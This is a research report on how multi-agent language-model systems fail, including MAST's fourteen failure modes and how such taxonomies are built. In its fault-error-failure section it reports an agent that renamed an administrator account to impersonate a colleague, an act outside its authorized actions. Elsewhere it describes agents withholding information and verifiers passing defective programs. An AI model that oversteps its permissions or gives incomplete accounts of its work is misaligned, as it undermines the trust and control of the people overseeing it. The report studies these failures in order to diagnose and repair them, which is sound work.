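# Empirical taxonomies of why multi-agent language-model systems fail

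## What multi-agent systems are and what counts as a failure

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents, each with its own instructions and context, that exchange messages to complete one task. Developers use these systems to write software, solve mathematics problems, answer research questions and carry out everyday tasks in applications. The systems fail often, and since 2025 several research groups have read the logs of failed runs and sorted what went wrong into failure taxonomies, which are lists of named and defined categories. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the best-known one, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). MAST has fourteen failure modes, which are named, recurring ways in which a run goes wrong, grouped under system design, inter-agent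 misalignment and task verification.

### Agents, frameworks, harnesses and traces

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it standing instructions, a running record of the work so far, and tools such as a code interpreter or a browser. Cemri and colleagues define an agent similarly, by its prompt (the initial state), its conversation record (the current state) and its ability to act on an environment. The text the model receives at each call is its context. An agent has no access to a fact in another agent's context until it receives it in a message, and much of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems follows from this.

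A multi-agent framework is the software that defines the agents, their roles and the order in which they act. ChatDev, for example, models a small software company, with agents that have titles such as chief executive officer and chief product officer. MetaGPT also produces software, while AG2 is a more general toolkit that developers use to build their own teams of agents.

The harness is the code around the agents that calls the models and tools, passes messages and reports the final answer. It is useful to distinguish the harness from the agents because it can fail while every agent does its work, though Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count it as part of the agent. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user of PraisonAI, an open-source framework, who saw a handoff between two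 agents return no task. By that account, the fault was in the order of two operations in the code. The software added the user's message to the chat history only after the model had processed the handoff, so the receiving agent had no message to read.

A trace is the full log of one run, with its messages, tool calls and results in order. The traces that Cemri and colleagues studied to build MAST average more than 15,000 lines of text. Wang and colleagues excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters from their study because they reasoned that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass.

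### Common arrangements

Developers divide a task among agents so that the agents can work in parallel, each agent can keep a shorter and cleaner context, different models can handle the parts that suit them, and agents can check or dispute each other's reasoning. How developers arrange the agents tends to depend on which of these benefits they want most.

In an assembly line, the output of one agent is the input of the next. MetaGPT works roughly this way, with one agent writing the requirements, another turning them into a design, and others writing and testing the code. A mistake in the requirements can then affect every later step. In a hierarchy, a planning agent splits the work and delegates the pieces to agents below it. HyperAgent, a system for repairing code, has a planner above agents that search, edit and run the code.

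A supervisor with specialists is a flat version of the hierarchy. The supervisor communicates with all the specialists, but they mostly do not communicate with each other, so one specialist's findings usually reach another only if the supervisor passes them on. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator supervises a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. In AG2's CaptainAgent teams, a manager assembles a group of experts for the task.

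Debate systems have a weak central coordinator or none. Several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers, and then revise or vote. The hope is that some agent will object to a wrong answer, though discussion does not guarantee this. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 456 traces as failures of communication and deliberation. In 156 of them, agents failed to challenge weak or conflicting reasoning or made poor use of strong evidence. In only 5 did agents block a resolution by holding on to incompatible positions.

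### A failed login in AppWorld

Cemri and colleagues illustrate their labels with a run from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday errands through simulated applications. In that run, a supervisor agent directs the work and a phone agent operates the phone application.

The supervisor instructs the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username and a given password. The log also contains the application's documentation, which describes the username field as the account's phone number. The phone agent calls the login function with the email address, and the application returns "Invalid credentials". The phone agent then reports that the credentials are incorrect and requests the right ones, but doesn't mention that the username has to be a phone number. The supervisor does not ask what format the application expects. Further logins fail in the same way, and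 the run ends with the task unfinished.

This trace is a very long file of messages, function calls and returned text, and nothing in it marks where the trouble began. The error message helps only a little, because it could mean either a wrong username or a wrong password. To understand the run, an annotator has to connect the description of the username field with the email address in the supervisor's instruction, and then notice what the phone agent left out of its messages. Such omissions are harder to find than a crash or a false statement because they don't appear on any line of the trace.

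Cemri and colleagues label the segment "information withholding", one of the modes under inter-agent misalignment. The label applies when one agent had relevant information and did not pass it to an agent that needed it, whether or not the omission was intentional. A later paper, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, has a category for the same pattern, poor information sharing, which contains 29 of its 456 communication and deliberation traces.

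The label goes into a dataset, which the paper calls MAST-Data and the public repository lists as *MAD*. Each of its 1,642 records gives the system, the model behind it, the benchmark task, the full trace, and a yes or no for whether each of the fourteen modes occurred anywhere in the run. Cemri and colleagues also have their annotator, usually a language model, give a written reason, but a "yes" under information withholding does not by itself identify the phone agent or the step at which it left out the format.

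It would be hard to single out one agent as the cause here. The phone agent had the requirement but did not mention it. The supervisor supplied an unsuitable username and asked nothing further after the refusal. Either agent could probably have rescued the run alone, and the paper's description mentions both omissions. A developer might reasonably blame neither agent and look instead at the design, which did not require the phone agent to pass on an application's requirements.

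### Fault, error and failure

Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run in which the system does not achieve its intended task objectives. This definition applies to the outcome of the whole run, but it does not specify how to determine whether the objectives were met.

A crash or an exception often shows that conventional software has failed, but failures in agent systems are harder to detect. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, about 75% of the failures in its tests were silent: the run completed without an error signal and returned a response that looked plausible but was unusable. Researchers therefore need a reference answer, a set of software tests or a human judge before they can count failures. For part of MAST-Data, people checked whether the systems had completed their tasks. The login case is easier to identify as a failure than most because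 the application explicitly refused the request.

Wang and colleagues give a more formal account, which shows what the simple definition leaves out. They write a task specification as

$$S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B),$$

where $G$ is the condition that the final state must meet, $I$ is the set of conditions that must stay true along the way (the invariants), $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of authorized actions and $B$ is the budget. A run is a sequence of states $x_t$, actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$, and it ends in a state $x_T$. The system completes the task if $G(x_T)$ holds. It completes the task within policy only if, in addition, every action $a_t$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}$ and the invariants hold wherever they apply.

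Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run in which $G(x_T)$ does not hold, so a system that reaches the goal by forbidden means would count as a success. A run can also produce the right answer through a defective process. Wang and colleagues found one such run among the 96 they annotated using a language model, and they excluded it from their outcome statistics.

The terms for what happens inside a run come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people must be able to trust. A fault is a candidate cause of an error. An error is a deviation in the system's state. A failure is a violation of the service specification, which here usually means that the system does not meet the task goal.

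In the login case, the phone agent's omission is a fault, and arguably so is the supervisor's choice of an email address. The resulting error is that the supervisor's context contains a report of bad credentials but not the requirement that would explain it. The failure is that the task was not completed. An error does not have to lead to a failure. If the supervisor had asked about the format and received the answer, the run could still have succeeded despite the refused login.

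The three can also be far apart. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the repository not copied and the account still under the wrong name.

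The fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The error was the assumption, reused in every later turn, that Alex Turner had received the question. The failure was the missing repository and server. A limit on waiting time would have ended the run sooner without getting the question to Alex Turner, but it would look like the natural fix to an annotator who read only the end of the log, where the agent is stuck in a loop. The run also breaks the specification in a second way, because the task did not authorize the agent to change the user directory.

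The phrase "failure mode" blurs these distinctions. Information withholding, for example, happens during a run, so in dependable computing it counts as a fault or an error, which may or may not lead to a failure. The phrase is too well established to replace, so this report uses "failure" for the unmet goal and "failure mode" for the label an annotator assigns.

### Why success rates did not suffice

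Before these taxonomies, researchers mainly compared multi-agent systems by the share of benchmark tasks each solved. Cemri and colleagues report failure rates from 41% to 86.7% for seven open-source systems. They also note that the gain is often minimal over a single agent or a simple baseline such as best-of-N sampling, in which one model produces several answers and a selection step keeps the best.

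The range of failure rates needs careful handling, because the systems did not all attempt the same tasks. The combinations in the human-labelled part of their data give an idea of the spread:

| System | Benchmark | Kind of task | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | ProgramDev | Writing small programs | GPT-4o |
| MetaGPT | ProgramDev | Writing small programs | GPT-4o |
| OpenManus | ProgramDev | Writing small programs | GPT-4o |
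| HyperAgent | SWE-bench Lite | Repairing reported bugs in existing code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| AppWorld | Test-C | Errands through simulated applications | GPT-4o |
| AG2 (MathChat) | GSM-Plus | School mathematics problems | GPT-4 |
| Magentic-One | GAIA | Questions that require web search and files | GPT-4o |

The failure rates cannot be used to rank the seven systems, because the systems were tested on different tasks. A system that fails on half of a set of bug reports may be better built than one that fails on 41% of a set of school problems. The rates also come from older models, ranging from GPT-4 (2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and the same frameworks may fail more or less often with the models of late 2026. Still, the rates show that failures were common enough, across quite different tasks, for researchers to collect and compare them.

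A failure rate also doesn't show a developer much about what to repair. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks in general for reducing performance to a single number and leaving the reasons for failure unexplained. It applies MAST to agents for IT operations for that reason. A benchmark score counts the AppWorld login failure as one failed task, the same as a run in which the model could not write a valid function call. But the login failure might need only a rule that specialists forward the requirements of the applications they operate, while the function call problem may call for a stronger model.

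A taxonomy is useful for choosing between such repairs only if its labels are reliable. Two people who read the login trace might agree on every event and still choose different labels, one for the phone agent's omission and the other for the supervisor's failure to ask a question, and a language model might choose a third.

The login trace also raises the question of how many failures have no single faulty agent. The more common these failures are, the more developers need to work on the messages between agents, the design of the team and the harness, instead of mostly improving the agents one at a time. MAST-Data cannot give the number directly because its yes-or-no marks apply to whole runs. Other researchers have labeled each failed run with one responsible agent and a decisive step, as in the Who&When dataset, but this format cannot record a failure that two agents share.

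## How a taxonomy is built from failed runs

People created the category "information withholding" by reading the log of the failed AppWorld login along with other runs, noticing that several went wrong in a similar way, and naming the pattern. Cemri, Pan and colleagues did this by hand for MAST, using grounded theory, a method from sociology. Later groups had language models do most of the reading, and some also fixed part of the taxonomy's structure before the reading began. These choices affect every percentage that researchers later calculate, because an annotator can only count a failure that has a category.

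### Grounded theory and the making of MAST

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out the grounded theory method in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). The researcher starts without a hypothesis, labels concrete incidents in her material, groups the labels into categories, and keeps revising the categories as she reads more. Lu, Yu and colleagues point out in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) that this suits the study of agents because it leaves room for behavior that nobody anticipated. Each category also stays linked to the incidents behind it, so another researcher can check it.

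Building the taxonomy begins with theoretical sampling, or choosing the next material for what it might add to the categories. Cemri, Pan and colleagues chose five frameworks that differed in purpose and organization, ran them on two types of task, and collected 150 traces. Such a sample is good for finding varied failures but a poor basis for estimating how common each one is, because the researchers did not draw it at random from a larger population of runs.

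In open coding, the researcher attaches a short label, called a code, to each passage that seems to matter. For the login run, an annotator might write "leaves out the username format" beside the phone agent's report and "retries without asking" beside the supervisor's next instruction. Six annotators coded the MAST traces, and each spent more than 20 hours doing so. If each trace had one reader and the total came to about 120 hours, a reader had 48 minutes for a trace of 15,000 lines, or a little over 300 lines a minute. The pace may have been slower, because 20 hours is a minimum and much of a trace is code or tool output that a reader can skim. Still, a reader working at close to this speed could easily miss an omission like the phone agent's.

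Annotators write memos as they code, to record why they chose a label and what they are unsure about. In a memo on the login run, an annotator might ask whether an agent can withhold information without knowing that it matters, which MAST's definition allows.

Constant comparison means checking each new incident against earlier incidents with the same code, and against neighboring codes. Suppose an agent in one run withholds a fact, and an agent in another run guesses at the meaning of an ambiguous instruction instead of asking. The annotators could put both runs under a broad code such as "poor communication", or they could use separate codes for withholding information and failing to ask for clarification, as MAST does.

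Lu and colleagues describe two stages for organizing the resulting codes, axial coding and theoretical coding. Axial coding links codes across documents, for example by cause or consequence, and groups them into categories. Theoretical coding arranges those categories into an account of the whole phenomenon. MAST sorts fourteen failure modes into three groups, so it is closer to the product of axial coding than to a theory of how systems fail.

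Researchers stop analyzing new material when it no longer produces new codes, a point called theoretical saturation. The MAST annotators judged that they had reached it with the 150 traces. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, and people who have worked with the same codes for 20 hours may stop noticing failures the codes don't cover.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues then had three annotators at a time independently label the same traces, and revised the draft until agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88). This improved the definitions, but the group had to redefine, merge or drop any pattern that careful annotators could not label consistently, even if the pattern was real.

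### A stopping rule that others can check

Lu and colleagues turned grounded theory into a program, AutoTraceGT, in which language models do all the coding. It works through the runs in batches. One model codes each run, and a second groups the codes from the batch into categories. A third compares these with the codebook, which is the running list of categories, and records whether it added, merged, split or flagged each one. If $a_t$ is the number of categories added in round $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold, the program stops when

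$$a_t < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad a_{t-1} < \varepsilon.$$

Anyone can check the record to see when new categories stopped being added. But the rule depends on how readily the third model adds a category, and that model is instructed to merge a new category into an existing one whenever the two are compatible. Additions would therefore fall to some extent even if new behavior kept appearing in the runs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule differs from saturation as qualitative researchers understand it. They suggest that a better rule would also depend on how many examples each category has and whether the relations between categories have stopped changing.

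### Sorting 3,211 failed debates

The taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* comes from a much larger corpus than MAST's but a narrower kind of system. Teams of open-weight models, usually with three, five or seven agents, debated 7,300 tasks from eight datasets. The tasks included medical questions, financial calculations, ethical judgments and programming problems. Of the debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers kept the 3,211 that had gone beyond the first round, because they wanted to study failures that arise in discussion.

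They fixed six top-level dimensions at the outset:

- reasoning and task understanding
- communication and deliberation
- consensus and decision
- recovery and correction
- coordination and orchestration
- use of tools and evidence

A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, then summarized each failed debate on a card and proposed three to eight short tags for it, with evidence from the debate. It assigned the tags to the six dimensions, except those that fitted badly. For each dimension, the model read a sample of 50 tags and proposed five or six narrower labels, which the researchers pruned by hand.

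The researchers used the unassigned tags to look for kinds of failure they had not expected. A program converted the text of each tag into a numerical vector and grouped tags with similar vectors into clusters. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, reviewed each cluster and matched it to an existing label, proposed a new label, or left the cluster unassigned. The researchers used the same method to subdivide any label with more than 600 distinct tags. Three labels exceeded that threshold: premature consensus, moderator or hierarchy failure, and persistent wrong framing after correction.

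This procedure covers far more runs than six people could read, but it loses one of the safeguards of constant comparison, which is that a human annotator who doubts a category can go back to the trace. The clustering step used only the wording of the tags, so it would group two different failures together if the model had described them in similar words. A failure that the model left off the card was unlikely to enter the taxonomy later.

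### One taxonomy for each system

Developers are meant to apply MAST and the debate taxonomy to systems that the taxonomies' makers never saw. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that any such list will miss some failures, however carefully its makers read the failed runs. Some failures can occur only in systems that have a particular agent role, and others can be recognized only by someone who knows the subject the system is working on. No general catalogue of multi-agent failures would include their example, a programming agent that commits to a greedy strategy (taking the best-looking option at each step) on a problem that requires dynamic programming.

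AdaMAST, a system from a paper that shares its first author with MAST, uses language models to create a new taxonomy from the traces of each target system. The taxonomy's three axes are fixed in advance, according to where a developer would make the repair. A failure is system-level if the fix is to repair the harness or the order in which agents act, role-specific if it is to change one agent's role, and domain-specific if it is to supply knowledge about the task.

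AdaMAST fills in these axes in eight steps. A model first describes the subject matter from a sample of traces, then identifies the agents and what each one does. Before the third step, a conventional program searches the traces for signals such as loops, cut-off answers and tool errors. The third, fourth and fifth steps each generate the codes for one axis, in two passes. The last three remove duplicates, check names and placement, and look for gaps in coverage, which can trigger repairs. Four language models must then apply the draft consistently to held-out traces before the taxonomy is used.

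The axes differ in how much of their content comes from the traces. Role-specific codes depend on the roles that the models find. A multi-agent system for competitive programming received 13 of these codes, while a simple solver-verifier pair for mathematics problems received none. For the other two axes, a model first suggests common kinds of failure from its general knowledge of such systems and subjects, and AdaMAST keeps a suggestion only if the traces support it. This excludes suggestions with no basis, but it is a weaker test than discovering failures directly from the traces, because a reader who already has a failure in mind can often find a passage that resembles it.

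Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues examined 203 complete records of taxonomies being built. The median taxonomy began with 24 candidate codes and ended with 20. Most lists shrank, but 15 grew, and the final lists ranged from 6 to 54 codes. The number of codes is therefore not fixed in advance, whereas asking a model for five or six labels largely fixes it.

### How many traces are enough

A developer who relies on MAST needs to know whether 150 traces were enough to find the failures that matter. The debate corpus allows a rough estimate because its researchers tested how many of their taxonomy's 26 specific labels, grouped under six dimensions, would appear in smaller samples. They drew ten random samples of traces at each size and counted a label as recovered if at least one trace in the sample had it.

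| Traces sampled | Share of labels recovered | Average number out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 21.0 |
| 200 | 91.9% | 23.9 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 25.8 |
| 3,211 (all) | 100% | 26 |

Fifty traces were also enough to recover all six dimensions and all 11 child categories, which the researchers take as a sign that the broad structure of failure is stable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six dimensions were in place before the sorting began and the child categories appear to be the subdivisions of the three very large labels. Even the rarest subdivision occurs in 153 traces.

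The test did not include a sample of 150, but the published counts make it possible to fill the gap. If a label occurs in $k$ of $N$ traces, the chance that a random sample of $n$ traces contains it at least once is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n} \;\approx\; 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{k}.$$

A random sample of $n = 150$ traces from $N = 3{,}211$ would contain, on average, about 23.4 of the 26 labels, or 90%. The missing labels would nearly always be among the same few rare ones. Poor information sharing, which occurs in 29 traces, would appear in about three out of four such samples, dogmatic disagreement (5 traces) in about one in five, and sycophancy (1 trace) in about one in twenty.

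MAST's annotators probably saw all the common ways in which their five frameworks failed. A mode that occurs in 2% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 150 random traces, while one that occurs in 0.5% of runs has only about an even chance. Modes specific to one framework are easier to miss. If the traces were split evenly, each framework supplied 30, and a mode found in 5% of one framework's runs would be absent about one time in five. Missing a rare mode has little effect on the percentages for common ones, but it could matter a lot to a developer if the failure is severe, such as deleting a customer's records.

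These estimates are probably optimistic. The labels already existed and a model had assigned them using the whole corpus, so a single tagged trace was enough to count as recovery. Annotators who start from nothing have to notice the pattern and decide, perhaps from one example, that it needs its own label. The test also could not detect kinds of failure that no label covers, and it used debates, which are more alike than the systems behind MAST. However, Cemri, Pan and colleagues chose their systems for variety, which should reveal rare failure modes faster than a random draw would.

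*Understanding Communication Failures* includes a more independent check of coverage. Annotators described what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates before they saw the taxonomy. The researchers then matched 93.4% of the errors described to a specific label and 98.1% to one of the six dimensions. Because they did the matching themselves, they may have been generous, but the result suggests that the taxonomy leaves out little of what people notice in debates of this kind.

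### Whether the categories emerge from the data

Researchers who use grounded theory often say that categories emerge from the data. Lu and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for this. They ran AutoTraceGT three times with the same settings on separate sets of runs, and the resulting codebooks resembled each other more than codebooks made with different data or a different model. When they changed the model and kept the dataset, the codebooks still overlapped more than expected by chance. The runs clearly constrain the categories. But these comparisons are a weak test, because codebooks from online shopping and from software repair would differ under almost any method. Lu and colleagues also note that they cannot rule out biases shared by all the models. They tested only single agents, so the results may not carry over fully to teams.

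What researchers can find depends heavily on which systems they choose. AdaMAST produced taxonomies for six domains, and Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues compared them using the Jaccard index, which is the number of codes two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.14, rising to 0.50 when they reduced each list to broad families such as looping or format violations. They conclude that no fixed checklist would suffice. Part of the difference comes from the method itself, since one of its three axes is for codes specific to the subject. The 0.14 would also be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between two taxonomies made separately for the same system, because a model does not choose the same names every time.

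The debate corpus is also weighted toward certain tasks. Of its 3,211 failed debates, 1,369 come from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Medical questions supply 281, so failures typical of them had fewer chances to become labels than failures typical of the other two tasks.

A taxonomy with dimensions fixed in advance can miss failures that involve more than one of them. Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's codebooks with an earlier taxonomy, handmade by experts, that assigns each failure to one module of an agent, such as planning or action. The codebooks covered between 73.7% and 90.9% of the experts' failure modes, depending on the benchmark, as judged by a model. They also contained patterns missing from the experts' list, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. The plan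 and each action are reasonable on their own, but they don't match, and a label tied to a single module can't describe that mismatch.

The same problem can arise between agents. AdaMAST attaches every role-specific code to a role, so a failure that two agents share, like the AppWorld login, must go under one of the two roles or become a system-level code about how agents pass on information. Either choice would be defensible, but the number of role-specific codes would then depend partly on how the models resolved such cases. That makes it a poor guide to how many failures have a single faulty agent. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues themselves describe the axes as a practical scaffold. They say AdaMAST "induces" a taxonomy and avoid the word "infer" because, in their view, there is no hidden true taxonomy to recover.

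The aims of the people who build a taxonomy may matter most, and they are easiest to see when written down as instructions to a model. In the debate study, the prompt for the summary cards told the model to focus on communication, coordination, orchestration, tool use and recovery. It did not mention errors of reasoning. The next prompt listed ten examples of good tags, including "premature consensus" and "answer drift", which are both labels in the final taxonomy, with 1,913 and 790 traces. The list also included "poor persuasion" and "overconfidence", but neither became a label, so the model did not simply return what it was given. Still, the study found that failures of recovery and consensus outnumber errors of reasoning using prompts that explicitly named recovery and consensus.

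A side result of the same study suggests that a prompt's wording can affect how many errors annotation finds. The researchers annotated 500 successful debates with a more neutral prompt, which asked for any error that the model could support with a quotation. Communication errors appeared in 34.6% of these debates, compared with 18.4% of the failed ones under the original prompts. The researchers attribute most of the gap to minor problems that only the neutral prompt picked up.

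MAST's annotators worked without a prompt, but Cemri, Pan and colleagues state that they looked for failure patterns that better system design could fix. That aim is sensible for people who want to help developers, and it does not make the patterns they found less real. However, it made a failure that only a stronger model would fix less likely to get its own category. If most of the labels in MAST-Data point to problems of design and coordination, that is therefore weak evidence that the underlying models were good enough.

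## The fourteen failure modes of MAST

MAST sorts its fourteen failure modes into three categories. System design covers flaws in the architecture, the instructions or the way the software manages the conversation. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination while the agents work. Task verification covers poor checking of the result and runs that stop too early. Cemri and colleagues published a share for each mode in April 2025 and revised the shares in October 2025. The shares are percentages of all labels, not of runs, because one run can have several labels.

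| Mode | When the label applies | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | The system breaks a requirement or constraint of the task | 10.98% | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its role and may act like another agent | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | The agents needlessly redo steps they have completed | 17.14% | 15.7% |
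| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of the context and the agent returns to an earlier point | 3.33% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognize that the exchange should end | 9.82% | 12.4% |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose its progress | 2.33% | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or incomplete information | 11.65% | 6.8% |
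| 2.3 Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.15% | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent does not share information that could affect another agent's decisions | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards or barely considers what another agent contributes | 0.17% | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's actions do not follow from its reasoning | 13.98% | 13.2% |
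| 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or met the goal | 7.82% | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | The system skips some or all of the checking | 6.82% | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | The system checks something important but does it inadequately | 6.66% | 9.1% |

Four modes make up 53% of the October labels: step repetition, reasoning-action mismatch, unawareness of termination conditions and disobeying the task. The five rarest make up about 9%.

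### System design

The main example of disobeying the task specification comes from having ChatDev write Wordle, a puzzle in which players guess a five-letter word that changes every day. Cemri and colleagues asked for a "standard wordle game" with a daily word, and ChatDev produced a program that drew its words from a small fixed list. Cemri and colleagues then wrote a more explicit prompt that ruled out a fixed word bank and required a new random word each day. The second program still used a fixed list and also accepted invalid input.

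They conclude that the trouble lies in how ChatDev interprets requirements, because a clearer prompt did not help. The second attempt does make ambiguity a poor explanation. But it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the team's design or in the underlying model, since GPT-4o might have ignored the same sentence when working alone. The revised requirement is also harder to meet than it looks, because a program without a stored word list probably needs an outside source, such as an online dictionary.

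Step repetition is the most common label. In a run on a bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library, HyperAgent's Planner produced the same paragraph twice about how to investigate a faulty 3D line. Its Navigator, the agent that searches the code, later planned the same search twice in identical words. The agents never reproduced the bug, and the Planner finally decided to wait for the user's response. Cemri and colleagues attribute step repetition to rigid turn configurations, which are rules that fix who acts when regardless of progress, though a model that failed to keep track of its earlier steps would produce much the same log.

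Disobeying a role is much rarer. In another matplotlib run, the Navigator worked out a possible fix, which was not part of its job, and then sent the Planner only the relevant code. Cemri and colleagues label this run as disobeying a role, because the Navigator came up with a fix, and as information withholding, because it didn't share the fix. The second failure could happen only because the Navigator had gone beyond its role.

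Loss of conversation history is the failure mode that depends least on the model, because even a very capable model cannot use messages it does not receive. The software cuts recent messages from the context, and the agent continues from an earlier point in the conversation.

The best example of a design failure in the paper's appendix concerns when to stop. AG2's assistant was given a problem about ribbon for gift bows that stated neither the amount of ribbon nor the size of a bow. The assistant correctly replied that the problem couldn't be solved without this information. A second agent, which manages the conversation, told it to continue and to put any answer in a box. The assistant explained again, and the second agent sent the same message again. That message allows the assistant to finish only by giving an answer, so it had no way to finish even though its reply was correct.

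Cemri and colleagues removed pure inefficiency from the taxonomy while refining it. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor and the Spotify agent took ten rounds of conversation to retrieve ten songs from a playlist, although the Spotify agent could have fetched them all in one action. MAST has no mode for this, even though such inefficiency sometimes multiplies cost or running time by ten or more. The taxonomy still covers some inefficiency, because its definition of step repetition includes repetition that only causes delay.

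### Inter-agent misalignment

A conversation reset is similar to lost history, except that the dialogue itself starts over. Cemri and colleagues apply this label, along with step repetition and disobeying a role, to the run with the faulty 3D line.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a taxonomy for agents that act for different parties and keep their state private. It argues that step repetition, lost history and conversation reset require a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. These three modes account for about a fifth of the October labels, which means much of MAST's distribution may not carry over to such systems. The argument is plausible for conversation reset but weaker for step repetition, because a single agent can repeat a search within its own context.

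An agent that fails to ask for clarification often guesses instead. One AppWorld task was to give five stars to every song in the user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked the supervisor for an access token, a code that an application issues after a successful login. The supervisor looked up the user's account passwords and used the password as the token. Cemri and colleagues had instructed the specialist agents to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever they needed it, but in this case the supervisor needed to ask.

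Task derailment can happen after an agent has already found the correct answer. In one AG2 run, the question was how much John spent at a market on three goats at \$500 each and two cows at \$1,500 each. The assistant correctly calculated \$4,500. It then subtracted this from the \$10,000 he had brought and answered \$5,500, the amount he had left.

Information withholding, the label for the failed AppWorld login, has the smallest share of any failure mode in the October version. Ignored input is nearly as rare, though that label might have fit at least one run in the appendix that did not receive it. In the run where the Navigator did not share its fix, HyperAgent's Executor agent stated that its output was "just an example", but the Planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed. Cemri and colleagues mention this mistake in their description of the run, but neither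 of the run's two labels is for ignoring another agent's input.

Reasoning-action mismatch is the most common mode in the category. In one example, HyperAgent was fixing a bug that made pylint, a program that checks Python code, print a long technical error when a user typed an unknown option. The Navigator agent found the code responsible and reasoned that this code should catch the error and print a friendlier message, but then told the Planner agent something else. Although this example involves two agents, the definition only requires a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own actions, so an agent working alone could also fail this way.

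The category's total, about 32% of the October labels, is therefore not the share of failures that happen between agents. Reasoning-action mismatch accounts for two-fifths of that total. Task derailment accounts for more than a fifth, and in the market example only one assistant drifted off task. Only information withholding and ignored input require a second agent by definition, and together they make up less than 3% of all labels.

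### Task verification

MAST classifies premature termination as a task verification failure, but it classifies the opposite problem, not knowing when to stop, as a system design failure.

The main example of incomplete verification is a chess program by ChatDev that passed every round of review but accepted illegal moves. Cemri and colleagues read the whole trace and found that the reviewing agents checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled and whether comments were missing. No agent compared the program's behavior with the rules of chess, which are easy to find online.

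MetaGPT also wrote a chess program. Its code had movement rules for pawns, followed by a comment marking where to add the logic for the other pieces. The tests covered those pieces, but each test only checked that the program allowed a legal move, such as a knight going from b1 to c3, so a program that accepted any move would pass. Cemri and colleagues assign this run two failure modes, disobeying the task specification and incorrect verification.

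The two programs have similar defects, and the checks on both failed to show whether the program enforced the rules of chess. The label depends on whether an annotator considers the checking unfinished or badly done, and MetaGPT's tests could reasonably count as either. For a developer, the distinction probably matters less than the shared remedy, which is to test whether the program rejects illegal moves.

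Cemri and colleagues describe verification as the last line of defense. If the verifier misses an earlier error, they want MAST to trace the failure to that error instead of blaming only the verifier. In the MetaGPT run, for example, the missing rules and the weak tests get separate labels. Cemri and colleagues recommend checking at several levels, from small tests of individual parts to a comparison of the finished product with the user's goal. They also found that MetaGPT and ChatDev, which have explicit verifiers, generally had fewer total failures than systems without them. This is weak evidence that verifiers help, since the systems worked on different tasks.

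### How the scheme changed between versions

In the first draft of their paper, from March 2025, Cemri and colleagues called the first category "specification and system design failures". They changed this to "specification issues" in April and still used that term in a later abstract, but the page for their poster at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, uses "system design issues".

The distribution changed as well. A workflow diagram in the April version has an older set of percentages than the paper's main results, so there are three splits to compare:

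| Source of the split | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow diagram, April 2025 | 37.17% | 31.41% | 31.41% |
| Main results, April 2025 | 41.77% | 36.94% | 21.30% |
| October 2025 | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.5% |

The fall in misalignment between April and October comes entirely from failing to ask for clarification, which dropped from 11.65% to 6.8%. The other five modes in the category rose very slightly in total. Over the same period the collection grew from a little over 200 traces to 1,642, so the drop could be due to the new runs rather than a change in how the systems behave.

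The April figures for rare modes rest on very few labels. All fourteen percentages match whole-number counts out of 601, which suggests a total of 601 labels, or about three per trace. If so, ignored input was labeled once and disobeying a role three times. The apparent elevenfold rise in ignored input by October therefore means little.

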